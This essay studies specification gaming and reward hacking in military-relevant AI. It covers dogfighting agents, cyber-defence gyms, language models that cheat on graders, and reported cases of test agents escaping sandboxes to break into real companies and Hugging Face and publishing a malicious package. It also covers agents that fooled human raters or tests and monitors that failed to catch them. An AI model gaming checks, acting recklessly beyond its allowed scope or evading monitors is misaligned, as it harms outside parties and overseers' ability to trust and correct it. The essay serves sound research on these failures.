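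Caution would have greatly reduced an agent's score under these rules. Suppose an aircraft flies head-on at its opponent at a constant speed and never loses its aim. Of all the damage it can do between 3,000 and 500 feet, 36 percent comes between 1,000 and 500 feet. An agent would lose that 36 percent if it broke off at 1,000 feet, which the U.S. Navy training manual *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* gives as the minimum range for tracking a target with guns. The manual also bans head-on gun attacks, so an agent that followed it fully would score nothing on such a pass.

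The hard deck makes a useful comparison because the rules did penalise hitting it. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that in earlier trials the company's agents had hit the deck almost half the time when they were on the defensive. The company set out to eliminate this before the final. In the last fight Banger tried to drag Falco down to the deck, and Falco stayed above it. Heron's agent had learned to respect the hard deck, which could lose it the fight, but it still ignored a limit that carried no such penalty.

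Lockheed's rewards had a similar gap. Its agent switched between three policies. One specialised in getting behind the opponent and was penalised for coming too close, but only in pursuit, where the danger was overshooting. The other two, the "shooters", had no such penalty, and their reward did not depend on the direction of attack, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Experts with flying and Air Force experience watched recordings and adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied, and the head-on attacks remained. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a weapons instructor.

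Two teams trained their agents separately, and the agents arrived at the same tactic. This suggests that the tactic came mainly from the shared rules, not from a quirk in one team's reward function.

### Gaming, discovery or a missing cost

It is harder to say whether the head-on attack was specification gaming, because that depends on what the designers intended. Falco did shoot down its opponents, which was the purpose of the exercise, whereas the circling boat never did what anyone wanted a racing boat to do.

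The tactic can reasonably be called a legitimate discovery. The 500-foot limit exists to keep pilots alive in training, as the U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* explains, adding that in the real world a pilot must consider the adversary. An aircraft with nobody on board can accept risks that a pilot should not. Banger thought that the training rules had given him habits that the agent could exploit, but he also said that in combat he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy", meaning a shot from in front.

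However, the rule does more than prevent training accidents. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. The published rules did not penalise that either. Javorsek also suspected that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" (The Next Web, 2020). He mentioned peculiar behaviour in the fights but did not identify any artefact.

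The evidence fits the view that the simulator left out a risk to the agent's own aircraft better than it fits calling the tactic either a discovery or specification gaming. Heron's agent made 213 kills and suffered 16 losses against other agents, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If one kill in ten had also destroyed Heron's own aircraft, through collision or debris, the ratio would have been just under 6 to 1, which is still excellent. If half the kills had done so, it would have been less than 2 to 1, and an air force might not want to trade expensive jets at that rate. An air force that would accept the true loss rate can reasonably call the tactic a discovery; otherwise, the agents were gaming a score that left out something it cared about. Nobody measured that rate, and the simulator wasn't built to measure it.

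### Later rewards for air combat

Some later researchers have tried to discourage collisions through the reward. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, trained an uncrewed aircraft to chase an opponent, lock on to it and fire its only missile. The aircraft earned 800 points for a missile hit and none for bringing the opponent down by ramming it.

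The agent learned to ram anyway, as one of two ways of downing its opponent. Li and colleagues do not explain why, but the rest of their reward function may account for it. On every step the agent lost points for its distance from the opponent and for not pointing at it. Both penalties shrank as it flew straight at the opponent, and an episode ended once the opponent was down, so a collision would have stopped the losses. Withholding the bonus made ramming score lower than a missile hit, but not lower than a long, unsuccessful chase.

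This is the clearest documented case of unintended behaviour in these air-combat studies, but it is a mild one. Missile hits earned more reward, and the best version of the agent hit its target with a missile in 96.5 to 100 percent of test fights, depending on how the opponent flew. The opponents followed fixed patterns and did not fight back, which probably made the intended behaviour easier to learn.

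A penalty for crashing works only if it is large enough. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023) set the reward at −1 when two aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. But an agent could also get −1 for a single step with an enemy directly behind it, so for that step a crash was no worse than a bad position. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised flying out of bounds more heavily. An agent that did so after shooting down two opponents was meant to finish with a negative total.

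The pull towards the enemy's nose or tail has not gone away. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), on teams of aircraft, includes this shaping reward:

(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

Here θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the enemy, d is the distance between them and D is a constant. The reward is highest when the aircraft points straight at an enemy at zero distance, which is a collision. Other terms penalise an aircraft's destruction and may well outweigh this one. A reviewer would need to know whether the simulator counts a collision as destruction.

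### From the simulator to the X-62A

After the trials, DARPA made the simulated fights more realistic before it let agents fly a full-size jet. In a February 2021 simulation, two AI-controlled F-16s fought together against one opponent, with missiles as well as guns and with restrictions on firing to protect friendly aircraft. Javorsek said in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* that earlier projects had often failed outside the simulator because some solutions relied too much on its digital artefacts.

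Pope and colleagues found that the same network's outputs differed by around one part in a million between graphics processors. With 50 decisions per simulated second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. The problem shows how closely an agent's success can depend on the conditions in which it trained, though it was not a case of gaming.

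The first flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, took place in December 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) counts 21 test flights by September 2023. After the first few flights, the new programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DefenseScoop. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

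*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. The public accounts do not give the reasons for these changes, so the changes are evidence that the simulator left many problems to fix, but not that the agents had been exploiting it.

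The biggest change affecting the head-on attack was the addition of safety rules to the task. The team trained and tested the agents for compliance with rules on collision avoidance, combat training and clear lines of fire. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to nose-to-nose engagements. The two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the 500-foot limit and 20 times the distance of Falco's closest reported passes.

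Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, a human counterpart to run-time assurance, but Kohler reports that none had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence that developers can train such an agent to respect a penalty once they include it. The evidence is limited, though, because officials did not tell DefenseScoop whether the agents beat the human pilot, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much fighting ability the agents gave up to keep their distance.

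The X-62A flights also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, uncooperative adversaries, or missions other than air-to-air combat. The flights therefore did not test whether the agents could manage with imperfect information, or whether an opponent who studied them could exploit patterns in their behaviour.

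As of 2025, DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements and the US Air Force's VENOM (Viper Experimental Next-Gen Operations Model) were expected to build on the flights. The DARPA programme plans to study fights between several aircraft when agents can see only part of the situation and conditions keep changing. No public account of these programmes, or of the Gripen flights with Helsing's Centaur, describes a learned exploit that appeared in flight.

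### The drone that attacked its operator

One often-repeated story appears to describe such an exploit. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. After losing points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

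Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. The story clearly illustrates a reward function with a missing penalty, and a repair that opens another loophole. But people could have invented it whether or not real agents behave this way, so it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely such behaviour is.

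The story also assumes that the designers included the operator in the simulation as something the drone could hit, and let the drone go on earning points after hitting the operator. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained two aircraft and no operator, so no agent trained in it could have learned to attack one.

### Training software to defend networks

Cyber defence has its own training simulators, known as cyber gyms. By 2025 researchers had built at least 32 of them. In a typical one, an attacker tries to take over the computers on a simulated network while a learning agent tries to stop it.

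*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), funded by the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, found that the reward in these gyms doesn't reflect every successful attack. The attacker and defender each make a move in every step of the simulation, but the gym calculates the reward only at the end of the step. If the attacker takes over a computer and the defender immediately restores it, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened.

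They checked the network after every move, not just at the end of each step, to see what the end-of-step checks missed. They used the Yawning Titan simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 computers connected in a line. The attacker attacked in 90 percent of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a computer or, in some versions, place decoys.

They compared three reward functions. The first gave a point for each step that ended with every computer clean. The second subtracted a point for each compromised computer, as many gyms do. The third subtracted a point only when the attacker held the whole network. They trained 25 agents for each combination and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of computers compromised per step, out of 50, so lower is better.

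| Who moves first, and whether decoys are available | Point for a clean network | Penalty per computer | Penalty for total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, no decoys | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| Defender, no decoys | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |
| Attacker, decoys | 0.90 | 12.53 | 22.84 |
| Defender, decoys | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |

When the attacker moved first, 0.90 was the best possible result, because each attack succeeded before the defender could respond. An agent that restored the computer every time would receive full reward in all 100 steps of an episode, even though the attacker had broken in during about 90 of them. The agent had no better option, so it was not gaming the reward, but a buyer who looked only at that reward would have thought the network was never breached.

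The penalty for total loss came closest to producing a gamed result. The defender could avoid it by keeping just one computer out of the attacker's hands. On a network of five computers, agents trained this way left an average of 3.78 compromised when the attacker moved first and there were no decoys. They may have learned to do just enough to avoid the penalty. On the largest network, another possible explanation is that the attacker so rarely held all 50 computers that the agents had little to learn from. Bates and colleagues chose this reward for the comparison, so this is not evidence of how often designers choose such a reward by mistake.

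The penalty per computer matches what a defender wants almost exactly, but agents trained with it usually did worse than agents given a simple point for a clean network. Their training was also much less stable on the larger networks. This looks more like a failure to learn the task than exploitation of a loophole. The exception was on networks of ten or more computers when the defender moved first without decoys, where the penalty worked better. In that setting, the network could end a step clean only if the attacker happened to do nothing, so agents trained with the simple point seldom earned it.

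In a larger study, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) added other training methods and a more realistic gym, MiniCAGE, which has 13 computers in three connected networks and 145 possible actions. They again found that simple rewards produced safer and more reliable defenders, provided the rewards matched the goal and agents could earn them often. Some of these agents used costly defensive actions sparingly, although their reward did not explicitly encourage this.

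Neither study reports an agent that discovered a surprising trick like the boat's, but both show that developers may have trouble noticing one, because earlier work in the field judged agents almost entirely by the gym's own reward. For example, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes an entry in a competition based on the original version of MiniCAGE. Its basic agent scored about −10 at best, while two alternative agents scored between −2 and −4. The improvement might reflect a better defence or more break-ins that the defender cleaned up before the end of the step, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

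## Language-model agents in tests and in real use

Few outsiders can test a missile battery, but many can test a commercial language model, and armed forces already use models from the same companies. Applying the results of these tests to military use therefore requires much less extrapolation than applying results from a boat-racing game.

### How training on tasks recreates the boat's situation

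When a developer trains a language model to write programs, the reward usually comes from automatic tests, which are a proxy for correctness. If the model writes code that only recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, training reinforces that behaviour, just as it reinforced the boat's circling.

Exploits that a model learns in training can reach customers. The model no longer receives rewards after training, so if it games a user's check, it is repeating learned behavior. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a commercial product, sometimes tailored its code to particular tests, at least partly because its training had rewarded this.

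Unlike the network that steered the boat, a language model can often identify a shortcut as unwanted. Nothing in the boat network's training indicated that races have a finish line, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what programmers and customers want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. They did this even though they showed awareness that users would not want it and disavowed cheating when asked. A failure by the designers to explain the task is therefore a much weaker explanation here than it was for the boat.

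### Gaming in reasoning models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They defined gaming much as Krakovna and colleagues do and built eight settings, five of which did not involve coding.

In one setting, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model could read the program that would check its work, and that program mainly checked the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then made up a summary of an article that wasn't there. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that its user switch to a different assistant. To make sure it wasn't just hiding advertisements, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it hid a similar message about a replacement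 for another tool.

Every leading model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026.

The more lasting result comes from four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after further training that included reinforcement learning. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings but only 43 percent in the others. The training had included many coding problems, so gaming apparently increased most on tasks that resembled the training. For a model that drafts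 target lists, the increase would presumably be closer to 43 percent.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models struggled with the more complicated settings before the extra training and could not have gamed them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their instructions may have been ambiguous and that they did not test long tasks.

### The boat race with language models

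Researchers have tested language models on a simplified boat race, which allows a more direct comparison with the old cases. The race comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based games that separate the reward an agent receives from a hidden measure of what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow squares in the right direction, and the hidden measure tracks its progress around the circuit. The agent can earn points without making progress by stepping on and off the same arrow.

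In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text. They tested four existing models in episodes of up to 50 steps, then trained smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family on the reward. The table shows the most informative results from Boat Race.

| Model | Reward received | Hidden measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the game | 9.4 | 12.7 |
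| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the game | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, trained on the reward | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, even after its reasoning had described the oscillation. This closely resembles the circling boat, but it is a weak case of gaming because GPT-5-mini received less than half as much reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. In the run that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began only after step 36.

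Çağatan and Zhao also hadn't told the models what the game was for. The 2017 paper acknowledges that such tests can be considered "unfair to the agent", which has to meet a standard it cannot see. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Its reward had been −20 before that instruction, so it had been playing badly rather than exploiting the reward.

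The training experiment is much better evidence. The small models started near the bottom on both measures. During training they learned the loop, which earned them almost as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking got for honest laps, while their hidden score stayed near zero. So modern language models can learn the boat's behaviour, in a version of the boat's game, when a developer trains them on the same kind of reward. But the experiment used tiny worlds and fairly small models, and the researchers ran out of money before the largest model finished training.

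Another of the games, which tests whether an agent will let people shut it down, shows why a good score isn't always reassuring. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the square that triggers a shutdown for an item to collect and walked into it.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training might teach a model to do its tasks or to seek high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

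Researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

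With a late snapshot, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

The researchers found that later snapshots also sided more with the grader against users or developers on trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the snapshots' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were simply more responsive to anything they had read.

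This suggests how a habit learned on coding problems could carry over to a command post. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could treat an officer who approves or rejects its suggestions as another grader. But nobody has tested this, and the snapshots were not products. Safety training might weaken the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders reward honesty.

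### Why rates differ so much

Rates of gaming vary widely between current models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which AI agents had a chance to cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and that two Claude models scored 4.1 percent. The rate was 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

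The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models at 4.1 percent, scored 11 percent on *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate that IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* mentions. The next model scored 39 percent, and Grok scored 78 percent. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

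Tests with planted opportunities to cheat probably overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work. Audits of tests that nobody designed to tempt models are a better guide. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites one such audit of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent, the agent had looked up a published solution or overwritten the tests.

Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating matters because agents have many chances to cheat each day (TechRadar quotes its report in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). If an agent cheats on 0.8 percent of its opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is about 55 percent. Gray Swan also believes that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but these rates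 alone can't establish it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal, which would also explain why developers' models differ so much.

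### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, gaming by language models caused damage outside the company that was testing them. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, inside computers that it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 challenges had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these challenges reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI ran so that models could install software packages, and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions.

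OpenAI calls this reward hacking, says it was a primary cause of the incident, and illustrates it with the circling boat. It also found that attempts to probe the training infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced these attempts.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

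### The four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and a fourth in September. All four occurred in tests built by a partner company, Irregular. Each test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic did not tell them which systems were off limits.

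Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a made-up company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real. In two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it continued the attack in all four.

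Claude Mythos 5 found a document indicating that its target's staff regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account and spent hundreds of steps looking for one, at one point searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

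The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could see was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to unrelated organisations, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has investigated this case less thoroughly than the others but does not think it was worse.

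Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases and no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. Even without concealment, the behaviour was not easy to catch. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 records, would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

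### Gaming, recklessness or a faulty test

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its own models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target shared the site's name. Since models from two developers made the same mistake in the same partner's tests, the tests are a likely cause. A properly sealed network would have prevented all of these incidents.

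But the misconfiguration explains only how the models got the opportunity. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement after replaying parts of the incidents in experiments. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly reached that conclusion about 1 percent of the time. In another experiment, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model much more likely to say so, but no less likely to carry on. The model abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

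A separate incident at AISI supports the same conclusion. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and named the networks they could attack. OpenAI reported 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions. But AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, so the testers again share some of the blame.

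The Claude incidents are better described as recklessness in a badly built test than as specification gaming. Breaking into a real company that did not hold the flag could not have raised Opus 4.7's score. Anthropic thinks that, on a simulated internet, publishing the package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's challenge. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, were trying to get credit for challenges they had not solved, so that incident is stronger evidence that gaming can do harm outside a test.

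### Whether simulated behaviour stays in the simulation

The incidents largely refute the claim that behaviour in a simulation stays there, at least for agents that act through computer networks, because a weak password works the same way on a real server as on a simulated one. The claim still stands for exploits that depend on false physics, such as box surfing or an exploit in a flight simulator's aerodynamics.

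The incidents also show a danger that the boat example could not. Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a simulation to justify actions it had recognised as wrong in the real world. Armed forces rehearse regularly, and a cyber unit might practise with an agent on a copy of a network before using it on the real one. An agent that mistook the real network for the copy could do serious damage without any specification gaming.

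These incidents are limited evidence about real use because they all took place in tests where the developers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models were far less likely to attack infrastructure under the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance about use by a military cyber unit, which might ask for a cyberattack and might also want the safeguards removed.

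In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Some of the improvement on tests like these could also come from models recognising a test and behaving better in it.

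None of these studies tested a model configured for an armed force. A military version might have stricter instructions about which systems it can access, or extra training that rewards it for pleasing its operators. An armed force that wants to run a model on its own isolated computers may choose one with openly available weights, and several of those did badly in Gray Swan's tests. Developers' rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, so a buyer would learn more from testing the model it plans to field than from any average.

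## The objection that gaming is easy to see

A buyer who tests the system it plans to field might expect to notice any gaming. Rudner and Toner, who think simple cases usually become obvious before deployment, give this expectation some support. They add that people will often detect problems quickly in narrow, well-defined jobs. A sceptic can extend this into an argument that gaming seldom reaches the field:

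1. A system that games its objective does something that looks wrong.
2. Before an armed force fields the system, somebody competent will watch what it does.
3. The system will behave on missions as it behaved in front of that person.

Rudner and Toner would not accept the whole argument, because they worry most about errors that "do not make themselves known in test settings". One of their examples casts doubt on the first premise. Amazon's hiring tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and engineers took several months to discover that it marked women down. A single three-star rating would not have looked wrong, since plenty of applicants deserve three stars. The fault showed only across many applicants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical decision-support system could escape notice in the same way, because every easily confirmed target on its list might be genuine.

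### What made the boat easy to catch

People can see an exploit only if somebody looks at the behaviour as well as the score, is able to judge that behaviour, and is watching under the conditions in which the exploit appears.

The boat's exploit was easy to see because OpenAI's researchers watched it play, they knew that a racing boat should finish the race, and it circled in the ordinary game rather than in some rare situation. The case is therefore a poor guide to how easily people would catch an exploit when one of these conditions fails.

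### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The target was 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but this experiment provided only ten transistors and a board of switches to connect them. Software wired up each candidate circuit on the real board, measured its output and bred from the best. The score was:

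a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. A circuit that averaged exactly 25 kHz but varied between 24 and 26 kHz would score about 92 percent of the points available for frequency. Circuits also scored points for a strong signal, even if it was only noise, because transistors so rarely oscillate by chance that evolution would otherwise have had no starting point.

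Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, but some other circuits also scored well. Dharna and colleagues call the score near-perfect, though Bird and Layzell say only that it was high. The researchers examined these circuits with an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, and found a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits were using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring software took 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the radio waves stayed steady long enough to earn a good score.

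In this case the first condition was not met until somebody connected the oscilloscope. A passer-by would have noticed nothing, and repeating the original measurement in the same room would probably have given the same good result. Connecting the oscilloscope could also change how a circuit behaved. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used it as part of their wiring and stopped working when he unplugged it, so anyone who examined them only with it attached would have thought they worked.

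Researchers can also fail to check what agents are doing, even when checking would be easy. Dharna and colleagues describe agents learning to fight small battles in StarCraft, whose rewards rose so steadily that the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's own, fairly competent software would take over their units and fight for them. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures bred to jump, some of which improved their scores nearly tenfold. Watching them revealed tall poles that fell head first and swung their feet into the air, which the scoring rule counted as a jump. Both exploits were about as easy to recognise as the boat's, but the scores alone looked like signs of progress.

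### The hand in front of the camera

The second condition can fail even when people watch closely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without a hand-written reward function. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained to maximise the approval it predicted. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

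DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on learning from human preferences, said that this approach lets a person spot and correct undesired behaviour. That is true of behaviour the person can recognise. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and was scored on people's approval. It learned to earn that approval by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

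OpenAI does not say how the researchers discovered the trick. They fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. Adding a second camera or making the robot lift the object would presumably have worked too. But more viewers or more clips would not have helped if everyone had kept watching from the same angle.

The boat's reward also didn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, so training did not tend to make the circling look acceptable. The robot's training, by contrast, reinforced whatever looked right to the people watching, including their mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem in a software agent whose human judges see only a log of its work. Training favours hiding error messages from the log if the judges are not suspicious enough, and filling it with detail they would rather not read if they are too suspicious. Telling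 the judges to be more sceptical therefore replaces one distortion with another, and giving them a fuller view seems a better remedy.

When an officer approves a target after reading a summary written by the system that proposed it, the officer is in a similar position to the people watching the robot. Even an officer who is very good at judging targets may be unable to see what the summary leaves out.

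### The organisms that played dead

The third condition failed in an experiment by Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. An organism that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so made more copies. Ofria wanted to study how organisms coped with harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from getting faster.

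He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate in the main population stayed level for a while, as he expected, but then began to rise.

The test always used the same input numbers. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers and to carry on as usual when they received others, so the test did not register them as fast. They did not need to understand what a test was, because deleting every mutant that copied itself quickly in the test left the ones that did not.

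Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms began performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main population and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

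Repeating the test would have worked against only one of these tricks. An organism that failed the test half the time would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests, but one that recognised the test's inputs would have passed every time.

The fault showed up in the record from the main population, which Ofria could watch all the time. Even so, it took him a while to realise what had happened, he told the science magazine Discover (2005). If he had seen only the test results, he would have had no reason to suspect anything. A defence ministry that tests a system before a war has nothing equivalent to watch until the war begins.

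### Software that does the watching

People cannot read everything that language-model agents do, so developers increasingly use other language models to check it. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive models on about 5,000 examples of gaming and honest work. The best classified more than 93 percent correctly, with no special training. This is good evidence for the objection, since stronger models were available and the examples covered many kinds of gaming.

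They did worse on long records of agents using tools, which are closer to military uses such as searching intelligence databases. On the two collections of such records, the accuracy of the four strongest models with complete results was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other material. The share of real gaming that they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. (The collections differed in other ways too, so the length of the records may not be the cause.)

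Reviewers may also need to see more than the behaviour. In a small experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 runs from the task description, the agent's actions and the result, but did not see how the grader reached that result. It was right 36.4 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. It missed most of the exploits and flagged most of the honest runs as exploits. Whether an action is an exploit can depend on what the grader checks, which is often not apparent from the action itself.

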